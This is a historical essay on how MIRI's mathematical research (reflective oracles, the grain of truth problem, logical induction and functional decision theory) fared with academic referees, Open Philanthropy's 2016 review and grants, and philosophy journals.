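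The idea took shape on MIRI's forum. Fallenstein posted an early model, *Topological truth predicates*, on November 15, 2014, four months before the forum's public launch. Christiano liked it but feared that few people would "wrap their head around it" in that form. He suggested a version closer to computer science, which he had discussed with the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and then worked on with Jessica Taylor. Another exchange with Christiano, in a comment thread, gave Fallenstein the kind of feedback a good referee provides and led to *Multibit reflective oracles*, posted in January 2015. The earlier oracle gave useful answers only about machines certain to halt, and the new one dropped that condition. By March there was enough material for Taylor to write a guide to it, *Forum Digest* (2015).

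Two papers followed that spring. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* applied the oracle to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. AIXI assumes that its environment contains nothing as powerful as itself, which Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) called "a pretty fundamental flaw" in their slides for the paper. They presented the work at AGI 2015 in Berlin that July. The other paper, *Reflective Oracles*, appeared in full as a preprint in August, and a five-page abridged version appeared in October at LORI in Taipei, a self-described workshop whose proceedings Springer publishes.

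Jan Leike then connected the oracle to an existing problem in game theory. He was finishing a doctorate at the Australian National University, and by the time of the conference he had a post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had studied players in a repeated game who learn about each other by updating probabilities. Each player starts with beliefs about which strategies the other might be using, and these beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give the other's real strategy a positive probability. Kalai and Lehrer showed that if all players have a grain of truth and act optimally on their beliefs, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium to within a small margin, ε.

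A suitable list is hard to find. It must include the best strategy for a player who believes the opponent's strategy is on the list, because the opponent may be reasoning in the same way. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrated this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do well by cooperating but each is tempted to defect. If the list contains only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever, the best response is already on the list: cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, then defect for good.

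A list of strategies that includes every best response can stop doing so when tit for tat is added. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) gives the example of a player who thinks the opponent will almost certainly always defect, but might be playing tit for tat. The best response might be to defect until the opponent cooperates and then play tit for tat. That strategy is not on the list, and adding it may make some further strategy the best response. Game theorists had found workable lists only for small examples, and had proved that certain desirable properties could not all hold together.

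Leike and his co-authors used the list of every strategy that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. This list is far larger than any earlier one and includes every strategy an ordinary program can compute. It also includes the best responses to the strategies on it, as the problem requires, because a player can use the same oracle to work out how to respond to others who are using it.

Having a grain of truth does not guarantee success if the players must also learn the rules of the game. A player who believes that an unfamiliar move could do permanent damage may never try it and so never learn that it is safe. To address this, Leike and colleagues used Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. They showed that this makes players explore enough to learn, and that their play then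 approaches an equilibrium. They also proved that a program can approximate a reflective oracle ever more closely, although it cannot determine how close it is at any point.

The paper appeared at UAI in June 2016, 19 months after Fallenstein's first post. Leike also included the result in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In its announcement, MIRI credited Taylor and Fallenstein with the oracle and Leike with leading the work that applied it to the problem. MIRI said the paper resolved "a longstanding open problem in game theory".

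This was somewhat too strong. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe the UAI paper as the first to solve the grain of truth problem. But they add that, because it concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling, it "did not fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to the problem as Kalai and Lehrer had posed it, and they supply one. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers, so they were partly correcting their own work. The UAI referees had accepted the paper with the gap in it, which fits Ernst's warning that conference referees may not check proofs. A journal referee with more time might have found it. The lead author, Cole Wyeth of the University of Waterloo, called the new paper a "journal version" of the old one in *New paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem* (2025).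 He wrote that no journal had published it yet "because peer review is slow".

### Why MIRI said its work fitted journals poorly

In 2016 a reader asked MIRI why its research so seldom became standard journal articles. MIRI's staff answered that they deliberately chose problems they thought universities and companies would neglect, and that they approached them differently from the nearest academic field. They gave the example of decision theory, where philosophers tend to ask which choice sounds reasonable to the person making it, while MIRI asked how to program a deterministic robot to choose well reliably. MIRI's question was hard to place in the existing debate between causal and evidential decision theory. The staff also said that MIRI's researchers were under less pressure to publish than academics are.

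This differs from what Soares had said a year earlier. If the problem is a strange motivation, an author can often fix it by rewriting the introduction. The introductions to *Reflective Oracles* and the grain of truth paper present the work as a contribution to game theory and the theory of learning agents, and do not mention dangerous AI. If the angle is unfamiliar, a new introduction won't help much, because the referees may not agree that the paper answers a question in their field. Each explanation could be true of some papers. The AAAI workshops on AI and ethics accepted papers that were entirely about the safety of advanced AI.

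Work on neglected problems could still appear in academic venues. MIRI gave neglect as a reason for its work on HOL, a system in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. In comments published by Open Philanthropy, it said that the theorem-proving community was lively but might not develop the tools that advanced AI would need. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a research associate, used HOL to build a chain of reasoning systems in which each trusts the next, and the specialists at ITP accepted the paper. The grain of truth paper was easier still to place, because its problem came from Kalai and Lehrer and game theorists had been working on it for over 20 years. MIRI's work fit academic venues least well when MIRI had posed the question itself.

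## The 2016 outside review and the logical induction paper

Most of the MIRI work that outside experts read in 2016 was of this kind. Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give MIRI and could not judge the mathematics, so it commissioned academics to read a sample. The reviewers answered much the same questions as a journal referee would, though they were not deciding whether to publish anything. Open Philanthropy then made many of the reviews public, which journals rarely do.

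### How the review worked

According to Open Philanthropy, the sample was five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. One was the HOL paper by Fallenstein and Kumar. The other four were about logical uncertainty: *Inductive Coherence*, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, an unfinished draft by Kosoy called *Optimal Predictors*, and logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favored newer staff, to learn whether MIRI's next hire was likely to do valuable work. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Christiano might have worked on, since he was one of its technical advisers.

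The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student, all anonymous. The internal reviewers were Christiano, Chris Olah of Google Brain, and Steinhardt and Amodei, who had argued with Yudkowsky about MIRI's strategy in 2013. Two of these four advisers read each of the written papers. Open Philanthropy used only one outside reviewer for the HOL paper because it had trouble finding people with the right background. No outside reviewer saw the logical induction result, which MIRI wanted to keep confidential at the time. MIRI did present it to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda would help make advanced AI safer. Finally, the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

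Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews of the three finished papers. Outside reviewers had to say what was new in a paper, whether the argument held up, whether it drew on the right earlier work, and how clearly it was written. They also had to estimate how long someone else, such as a graduate student in their own department, would need to get similar results. Open Philanthropy asked them how much the paper contributed to the study of reasoning with limited time and left the question of AI risk to its advisers, so an academic who dismissed MIRI's worries could still praise the mathematics.

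### What the reviewers thought

The HOL paper did best. Its outside reviewer called it "exceptionally well-written" and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer's main reservation was that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried their method on an actual program that updates itself. One adviser thought the paper was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. But both advisers doubted that practical AI systems would run into the problem it addressed, because they expected such systems to rely more on rules of thumb and learned judgment than on proofs.

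*Inductive Coherence* is about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements consistently with the logical relations between them. If two statements can't both be true, for example, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1, even before anyone knows which is false. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and two colleagues defined a property of this kind and gave a program that has it. The first outside reviewer saw no reason to want that particular property. The program was also extremely slow, and someone who needed an answer soon couldn't tell how close its current estimate was to the final one. This reviewer had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers with much the same reaction, and wrote that the researchers were "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities". The second reviewer was "not extremely impressed" and wanted concrete examples, but acknowledged that others might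 feel differently.

The adviser who reviewed it had a different objection. A program could have the property and still assign certainty to something it had not proved, as long as it would correct itself after more computation. A program that missed many patterns could also be safe if it was suitably uncertain. The adviser concluded that the property measured a reasoner's power rather than its safety.

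*Asymptotic Convergence*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, is about forecasting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish, so that feedback arrives later and later. The forecaster can consult a collection of "experts", which are other methods of prediction. If one of them always makes the best forecast possible from the available information, the paper's algorithm eventually matches its forecasts. One outside reviewer thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". The other thought a postdoc or junior professor would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write out a correct proof. This reviewer found several gaps in the paper's proof of the main theorem, but suspected that someone could repair it with considerable effort. They also found it odd, "if not self-defeating", to assume unlimited computing power when the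 problem arises from a lack of it.

Neither reviewer thought the result important, but they disagreed about other things. One believed that nobody had studied feedback delays that grow without limit, although the other listed nine earlier works on delayed feedback and pointed out that some already allowed such delays. One said the paper could be much better written, while the other found it generally well written apart from the proofs. Conference referees disagree in the same way, as the NIPS experiment showed.

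*Optimal Predictors* received very mixed reviews. Overall, Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for the HOL paper. It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years, and its advisers thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive. One MIRI donor, familiar with mathematics doctoral students at Oxford, considered this unfair because much of MIRI's work lay in turning vague problems into technical ones, and fast progress is easier in an established field than in a new one. This is a reasonable objection to the comparison, but it does not affect how difficult the theorems were to prove.

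The advisers also generally did not believe that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risks from AI. Their strong consensus was that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

### The $500,000 grant

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It settled on $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal, but saw a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

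Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving anything had little to do with the papers. It admitted its assessment could be wrong, especially since Christiano, who had thought about the relevant topics longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. It credited MIRI with describing the problem of giving an AI the right values early and in detail, when very few others did. It also felt it owed MIRI something for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

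Open Philanthropy's largest reservation was that it remained unconvinced of the value of MIRI's core research after "a great deal of effort" to understand the case for it. It also believed that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on AI risk in case people associated them with MIRI. Finally, it worried that MIRI had limited contact with academia and, apart from Taylor, very little practical experience with machine learning.

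### The odds Soares gave in advance

Before the reviews began, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked Soares to estimate how likely outside reviewers were to find each paper good, bad or middling. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, published the answers:

| Paper | Chance of "good" | What outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* | 40% or more | Not in the review |
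| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | Very mixed (with the advisers) |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | Unimpressed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | Impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | Unimpressed |

Soares's predictions were right for the two papers on logical uncertainty but not for the HOL paper, which he had expected most reviewers not to understand. He also wrote beforehand that he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. After the review of *Asymptotic Convergence*, he agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications to fill the gaps.

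Soares's predictions also show that MIRI had evidently submitted an earlier paper to IJCAI, a leading AI conference. He expected responses to *Inductive Coherence* to be similar to "the IJCAI reviews". Most reviewers, he thought, would find the paper well written and correct, but would doubt that the mathematics was hard and wonder what problem it solved. Soares did not say which paper the IJCAI referees had read or what they decided. But MIRI's list of papers from 2015 and 2016 has none at the main IJCAI conference, so they probably turned it down. If they did, and if Soares's summary is fair, they objected that they could not see what the paper was for, which differs from the "weird AI motivation" that he had blamed for rejections by journals.

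### MIRI's reply and Gregory Lewis's objection

In its announcement of the grant, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. Soares went further in his written comments, agreeing with "pretty much all" of the review whose writer thought a graduate student could have derived *Asymptotic Convergence* in a day or two.

Soares did contest some points. The other reviewer of that paper had asked why it left out the simplest standard method, which averages the experts' forecasts and gives more weight to experts with better records. On this point, at least, the reviewer had misunderstood the paper, and Soares answered that it contains an example designed to defeat this method. In the example, outcomes come in runs, each much longer than the one before. A fair coin flip decides whether a run is all heads or all tails, and the forecaster sees the outcomes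 only when the run is over, so the best possible forecast is always 50 percent. But after a long run of heads, an expert who always predicts heads has the best record, because that run outweighs everything before it. The weighted average therefore starts the next run almost certain of heads, when the true chance is again one half.

Soares's main defense was that the two papers belonged together. The first gave a way to respect logical relations between statements, and the second a way to learn from patterns, such as how often a 5 turns up among the digits of pi. Neither was very interesting alone, he wrote, but the simplest methods for the two tasks were incompatible, and Garrabrant and others found logical induction by trying to combine them. MIRI had counted the pair as a single result when it chose its best work, but the reviewers assessed each paper separately, mostly on how hard its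 theorems were to prove.

MIRI also complained about the selection of papers. A staff member said that Open Philanthropy had left out the grain of truth paper, the only one MIRI had sent that was written with academic publication in mind. Soares later explained that it had not met Open Philanthropy's other criteria. One reason may have been the wish to avoid conflicts of interest, since Christiano had co-written the earlier paper on reflective oracles. Including the grain of truth paper might have improved the overall verdict, but even Soares did not predict that reviewers would definitely like it.

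MIRI had warned beforehand that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If that is true, the bad reviews are weak evidence about MIRI's progress. But then no review of this kind could have counted against MIRI, which is awkward for an organization that asks the public for donations.

Gregory Lewis pressed this point in an online exchange with MIRI's staff that autumn. More than four years earlier, he had written that MIRI's lack of tangible accomplishments disappointed him. He thought the comparison with a graduate student was harsh, given how Open Philanthropy had chosen the papers, but he struggled to imagine a fairer review. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, Dewey had spent 100 hours on the question, and experts in the field had read the papers. Lewis argued that if people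 like that remained unpersuaded, the better explanation was that MIRI was working on the wrong problems or not doing much good research. He said that blaming their lack of understanding made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He also said he would have sent the best papers by academic standards, whatever constraints Open Philanthropy had set.

Soares replied that there were few papers to choose from, because MIRI had released only ten directly related to its agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. He also said he had meant to warn Open Philanthropy that these papers were poor evidence of MIRI's technical output, but its staff thought the warning applied only to the outside reviews. They therefore gave weight to their own advisers' opinions of the same papers. Soares admitted that he had answered Dewey's questions poorly until late in the process.

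Lewis is more convincing on quality. Soares agreed that the theorems in both papers were easy, and said that the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* had taken less than a week, so a failure to understand them can't explain the low marks. Relevance is harder to settle. Good reasons usually become clearer over 100 hours of study, which favors Lewis, but that counts for less if the person explaining them did it badly for most of that time.

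Lewis also bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of MIRI would be no more favorable. The loser would pay a charity of the winner's choice.

### How logical induction works

MIRI released *Logical Induction* on September 12, 2016, six days after it announced the grant. Garrabrant and colleagues started from an old argument for the laws of probability. In this argument, your probability for a statement is the price at which you will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. If your prices break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can make a set of bets with you, known as a Dutch book, that loses you money whatever happens.

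This argument asks too much of anyone with limited time. A bookmaker who knows a single mathematical fact that you have not worked out can also be sure of winning. To be safe from every possible bookmaker, you would have to know all the consequences of your axioms already. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore asked only that the prices be safe from bookmakers who also have limited time. Their definition has four parts:

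1. A *deductive process* releases more and more proved statements day by day, like a slow theorem-proving program.
2. The reasoner announces *prices* each day. If ℙₙ(φ) = 0.5, anyone can buy or sell shares in the statement φ for 50 cents on day n. A share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false.
3. A *trader* has a strategy for each day, which turns that day's prices into orders to buy and sell. The trader is *efficiently computable* if a program can work out the strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.
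4. A trader *exploits* the prices if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. To find the possible values on a given day, one considers every way of labeling statements true or false that fits what the deductive process has released so far.

Prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit satisfy the *logical induction criterion*, and a reasoner with such prices is a *logical inductor*.

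For example, suppose the reasoner prices the statements "the nth digit of pi is a 7" for larger and larger n, and no fast method can predict distant digits. If the reasoner keeps the price at 15 cents a share, a trader can sell one share, wait until the deductive process reaches that digit, and then sell another. Since about one digit in ten is a 7, the trader collects 15 cents per share and pays out about 10 on average. The trader can keep its stakes small enough to limit its losses during an unlucky stretch, and its profit grows without limit, so the reasoner does not satisfy the criterion. If the price stayed at 5 cents, a different trader could profit by buying. The price must approach 10 cents to prevent both strategies from making unlimited profits.

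The probability a reasoner assigns to a claim about a particular digit should change once the reasoner has had time to compute that digit. In slides for a talk on the work of Garrabrant and colleagues, Critch gave the example of whether the tenth digit of √10 is a 7. He suggested a probability of 10 percent after a minute, 1 percent after a day and 0 percent eventually.

The same argument covers any pattern that a fast program can find. Suppose such a program produces an endless list of provable statements whose proofs get longer and longer. If the prices of later statements stayed low, a trader could profit by buying them all and waiting for the proofs. So a logical inductor learns to assign each new entry a high probability long before its proof arrives. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, compared this to the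 mathematician G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced formulas without proofs. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he had reason to believe the next.

A logical inductor can also have sensible beliefs about itself. One example is the statement "on day n, the price of this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and its shares are too cheap. If the price is 50 cents or more, the statement is false and its shares are too expensive. As the reasoner sees more such statements, its prices for them approach 50 cents. A trader can't profit from the tiny difference that remains, because the definition requires strategies to respond to prices without sudden jumps. Reflective oracles avoid a similar paradox by answering at random.

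Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can compute prices like these. For any single trader, there are prices at which its strategy calls for no trades. The program combines many traders into one "supertrader", adds more of them each day, and looks for prices at which the supertrader makes no trades. Every efficiently computable trader is eventually included, so none can go on making money forever.

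The program is useless in practice, and the paper calls its account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The program has to simulate a growing crowd of traders, most of them pointless, and find prices that suit them all. Its guarantees describe what happens in the long run, with only poor bounds on how long that takes. It also has no way to decide which questions to spend computation on.

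Some of the complaints about *Inductive Coherence* still apply, since the program is very slow and its user can't tell when an estimate has become reliable. But Garrabrant and colleagues had a much better answer to the reviewer who asked why anyone should want that property. They listed 17 things that people had wanted from a theory of reasoning about mathematics, some since the 1950s or earlier. They designed the program to meet only two of these, being computable and being hard to exploit. Ten more followed from the criterion, including good calibration and consistent beliefs in the long run. Of the other five, one can't be combined with the rest, the program fails two, and it is unclear whether it meets the last two.

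### Publication

Nine days after the preprint appeared, Garrabrant and colleagues also posted the paper to an online archive for computational complexity research. That autumn, MIRI staff told a reader that they were submitting it to journals and would announce any change in its status. They also said that MIRI planned to publish more in venues like UAI, but that a nonprofit would be foolish to recreate the pressure to publish that academics face.

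No journal publication seems to have followed. MIRI's *Revisions*, an incomplete history of changes to its papers, lists four versions of the preprint, the last from December 2017, and an abridged technical report. It mentions no journal for either, although it names the journal for a decision theory paper. Garrabrant and colleagues' web page for the paper still called it a preprint in July 2024. A journal may have rejected it, or the authors may have given up on the plan. The full paper, with all its proofs, would have been demanding for any referee to review.

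A short version did pass peer review and appeared in July 2017 at Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK), a conference for computer scientists, philosophers and economists who study reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues gave it a title that philosophers would recognize, since "logical omniscience" is their name for the assumption that a reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs. They presented the criterion as an answer to the philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells, who had called for a weaker version of the Dutch book argument. They explained its use for AI in terms of robust and reliable systems, much as Steinhardt had advised in 2014, and did not mention superintelligence. They left out the proofs for lack of space and referred readers to the preprint, so the TARK referees may have accepted the idea without checking the mathematics behind it.

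The early response from academics was modest but friendly. Someone gave a talk at the University of Cambridge on the paper by Garrabrant and colleagues, and a blog read by research mathematicians also discussed the paper. Lewis discounted the first blog posts because he thought they came from former staff and others already close to MIRI. Soares answered that one of the bloggers, Scott Aaronson, was on good terms with MIRI but had never worked with it.

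### The second review and the 2017 grant

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. The annual amount was two and a half times the first grant and not far below what Open Philanthropy had decided against giving in 2016.

The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher. The researcher was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers rated the researcher's work just as highly. Until then, Open Philanthropy had found nobody of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical research. Its second reason was that it had made several more AI safety grants since 2016, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

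Open Philanthropy said that it would not generally give a lab this much because of one good review. But it already liked other things about MIRI, including its values and unusual perspective, and the review strengthened the case for MIRI. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy skeptical that MIRI's research was valuable, but the claim that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable" had become much more solid. A funder can act on a small chance of a large benefit, while a referee usually has to decide whether the paper at hand is good enough.

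Lewis lost his bet, and Shulman had the $1,000 sent to MIRI. Lewis took some comfort in thinking that MIRI must be doing better than he had supposed. But the bet was only about whether the next evaluation would be more favorable, and his doubts about relevance were still close to those of Open Philanthropy's advisers.

The 2016 academics and the 2017 reviewer read different papers, so their opinions don't conflict. The academics thought two results were easy, and MIRI agreed, while the 2017 reviewer, a leading researcher, admired a much stronger result. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests that an outside expert could appreciate MIRI's mathematics without years of conversation with its staff, if the result was good enough.

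Bad writing explains less of the reviewers' response than MIRI suggested when it wondered whether its "exposition is weak". The HOL paper got high praise for clarity, and the adviser who saw little use for *Inductive Coherence* thought it "significantly better written" than the average paper they reviewed for conferences. The reviewers lacked an explanation of why anyone should want the result. MIRI's explanation, that the two papers together exposed a conflict between two kinds of good reasoning, was in a blog post.

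The reviewers also thought better of papers that fit an existing field. Fallenstein and Kumar, who was himself a theorem-proving specialist, built something that others in that field already knew how to value. *Asymptotic Convergence* used the language of online learning, the study of forecasters who improve as results come in, to address a question that researchers in that field were not asking. Soares had told Beckstead that reviewers would dislike the paper because of a vague sense that it forced a problem into a place where it did not belong, and he added that they would be right.

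## Functional decision theory and the philosophy journals

Philosophers have argued for decades about decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, so MIRI's work on it had an obvious academic audience. MIRI's staff thought their approach suited philosophy journals poorly, but they submitted some of it anyway. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), which argues for functional decision theory, was published in *The Journal of Philosophy*. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a fuller account of the theory, but a philosophy journal rejected the paper and it is still a preprint.

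### How the theory works

Both papers introduce functional decision theory (FDT) with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. The two are in separate rooms and cannot communicate, but they know that they reason in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent these payoffs:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

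Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent considers only what her action would cause, and nothing she does can affect her twin. If the twin cooperates with probability p, the agent expects 1,000,000p dollars from cooperating and 1,000,000p + 1,000 dollars from defecting. Defecting is $1,000 better whatever p is, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the action that she would most like to learn she had taken. If she learned that she had cooperated, she would infer that her twin had too and that she was getting $1,000,000, whereas if she learned that she had defected, she would expect $1,000. She therefore cooperates.

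Under FDT she also cooperates, but for a different reason. She treats her choice as the output of a mathematical function that her twin is also computing. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, they give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. She considers what would happen if the function's output were "cooperate" and if it were "defect". In each case her twin's choice matches hers, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000.

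EDT and FDT recommend different actions in a case called XOR Blackmail. An agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumor is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. The letter arrives. Under EDT she pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. Under both CDT and FDT she refuses. Paying doesn't affect whether there are termites, so an agent who would pay loses $1,000 when her house is sound, and one who would refuse gets the letter only when she has termites and would have lost the $1,000,000 anyway.

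FDT requires an agent to work out what else would be different if a function gave a different output, and both papers acknowledge that nobody has a general method for doing this. A function has only one output for a given input, so an agent who imagines a different one is imagining something mathematically impossible, like 6288 + 1048 equaling anything but 7336. The answer seems clear in the case of a twin, but Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a general method "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

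### The paper in *The Journal of Philosophy*

In May 2017, Soares and Benjamin Levinstein, a philosopher with posts at Rutgers and the University of Illinois, presented an early version of their paper at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle. In it, they acknowledged MIRI's funding and described FDT as a generalization of a theory Wei Dai had posted on LessWrong in 2009 and as the successor to one Yudkowsky had published through MIRI in 2010 (Soares and Levinstein 2017).

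The anonymized journal manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* replaces its citations to Dai and Yudkowsky with the words "citations redacted", so a referee would not have learned from it that the theory came from a blog and a small institute. The referee could have found this out at once by searching for the title, because MIRI had announced the paper on its website in March 2017. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI also recommended the paper as a general introduction to its decision theory.

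Much of the debate in decision theory is about Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take a closed box alone or take it together with a clear box containing $1,000. An accurate predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind, and otherwise left it empty. CDT recommends taking both boxes, while EDT and FDT recommend taking only the closed box. Because philosophers disagree so much about this case, Levinstein and Soares did not treat it as decisive and built their argument on cases where they expected the right answer to be less controversial.

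The title comes from a story about a man who meets Death in Damascus, flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting for him there. In a variant by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, Death has already predicted which of the two cities the agent will be in tomorrow. Her life is worth $1,000 to her, and for $1 she can buy a coin whose result Death can't predict. If she uses the coin to choose the city, she has an even chance of survival, worth $499 after paying for the coin. Otherwise she will certainly die. But under CDT she treats Death's location as independent of her choice. At least one city therefore always seems to offer a free chance of survival worth $500 or more, so she turns down the coin and dies.

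Levinstein and Soares conceded that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, so they added a case aimed at every standard version. In this case, the agent can also climb Mount Olympus. Dying there is worth $500 to her, because she gets to talk with the gods, while surviving there is worth −$1. Wherever Death is, either city is worth more to her than Olympus, so CDT rules out the climb. FDT recommends it because Death will be wherever she goes, which makes the cities worth nothing and Olympus worth $500.

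This is a narrower case for FDT than the preprint's. Levinstein and Soares call their theory a sketch, admit that it is "underspecified in important respects", and leave the problem of impossible suppositions to later work. They also omit the cases critics have found hardest to accept, in which FDT tells an agent to take a loss she can plainly see and avoid.

### The paper that a journal rejected

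Yudkowsky and Soares sent their paper to a philosophy journal, where it went through one round of revision before Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed it. Schwarz described his report in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. He recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. He found this understandable, since serious problems remained after one round of revision. He did not name the journal, and people who later discussed the case on a forum did not know which it was. Schwarz still cited the paper as a preprint in a 2022 post, and the computer science bibliography dblp lists it only as a preprint.

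A referee's own account is better evidence than an author's summary of a rejection, which is the only evidence available for the papers Soares mentioned in 2015. But it is still one referee's view, and neither the editors' letter nor any other referee's report is public.

Schwarz thought FDT was wrong, but he said this was no reason to reject the paper, as he was "rarely convinced by arguments I read in published papers". His main objection was about blackmail. He thought you would be insane to refuse a blackmailer if a single payment of $1 would save you from ruin. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar case, in which the secret would cost the agent $1,000,000 and the blackmailer wants $1,000. She threatens only people she expects to pay. If e is the probability that she mistakenly threatens someone who would refuse, then refusing costs 1,000,000e dollars on average, while paying costs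 $1,000. FDT recommends refusing whenever e is below one in a thousand, even if the agent has already received the blackmail letter. If the blackmailer demanded only $1, the limit would be one in a million.

Schwarz answered that someone who is already facing blackmail can't choose not to be. He accepted that people who would refuse get fewer threats, and so may do better over a lifetime, but he argued that among people who face the choice, those who follow CDT do better. He also thought that giving an agent some pride and some concern for others, and letting it follow CDT, was a simpler way to make it resist blackmail and cooperate with its twin. He admitted that the argument had reached an impasse: "Neither of us can prove that their judgement is right from neutral premises."

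He had other reasons for not accepting the paper. He thought it made a significant point but fell short in its clarity, its use of the literature and its arguments. The table lists his main complaints, how a revision could have addressed each, and how Levinstein and Soares handled the same matter in their manuscript.

| Schwarz's complaint | What a revision could do | The Damascus manuscript |
|---|---|---|
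| The paper confuses "if I took one box" with "if FDT recommended taking one box" | Use the second form throughout | Defines expected utility in the second form |
| It says too little about how to reason from an impossible supposition | Admit the gap, but not fill it | Admits the gap |
| It claims that a theorem supporting CDT carries over to FDT | Drop the claim | Does not rely on the theorem |
| It says FDT "outperforms" its rivals in "fair" problems, without a neutral definition of either | Narrow the claim | Argues mostly from particular cases |
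| It ignores similar theories by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier | Cite and discuss them | Cites a different work by Gauthier, and not Fisher |
| Its criticisms of CDT and EDT are superficial or mistaken | Answer the best versions of both | Works through a leading version of CDT in detail |

Most of these complaints are about exposition and scholarship, and revision could have addressed them. Schwarz supplied wording that would have fixed the first. Adding the missing citations would have taken a few paragraphs, and their absence can't always be decisive, because Levinstein and Soares's manuscript has much the same gap. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 1994 article by Gauthier, but not *Morals by Agreement*, the book Schwarz had in mind.

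The second complaint is about substance. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. So if FDT recommends one box, supposing that it recommends two would imply that the closed box is empty, that it is full, and, as Schwarz put it, that it contains a round square. An agent who assigned probabilities under that supposition would also break the laws of probability, because she would have to stay certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out. Yudkowsky and Soares had admitted the problem and pointed out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. Rewriting the paper would not have solved the problem, but *The Journal of Philosophy* published a paper with the same problem, so a journal could accept the theory while the question remained open.

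Schwarz thought the paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of major revisions. He mainly blamed the rejection on writing that was "not nearly as clear and accurate as it could be", rather than on the authors being outsiders. A referee is not the best judge of his own prejudices, but the other paper supports his explanation, because it presented the same theory and Soares was an author of both.

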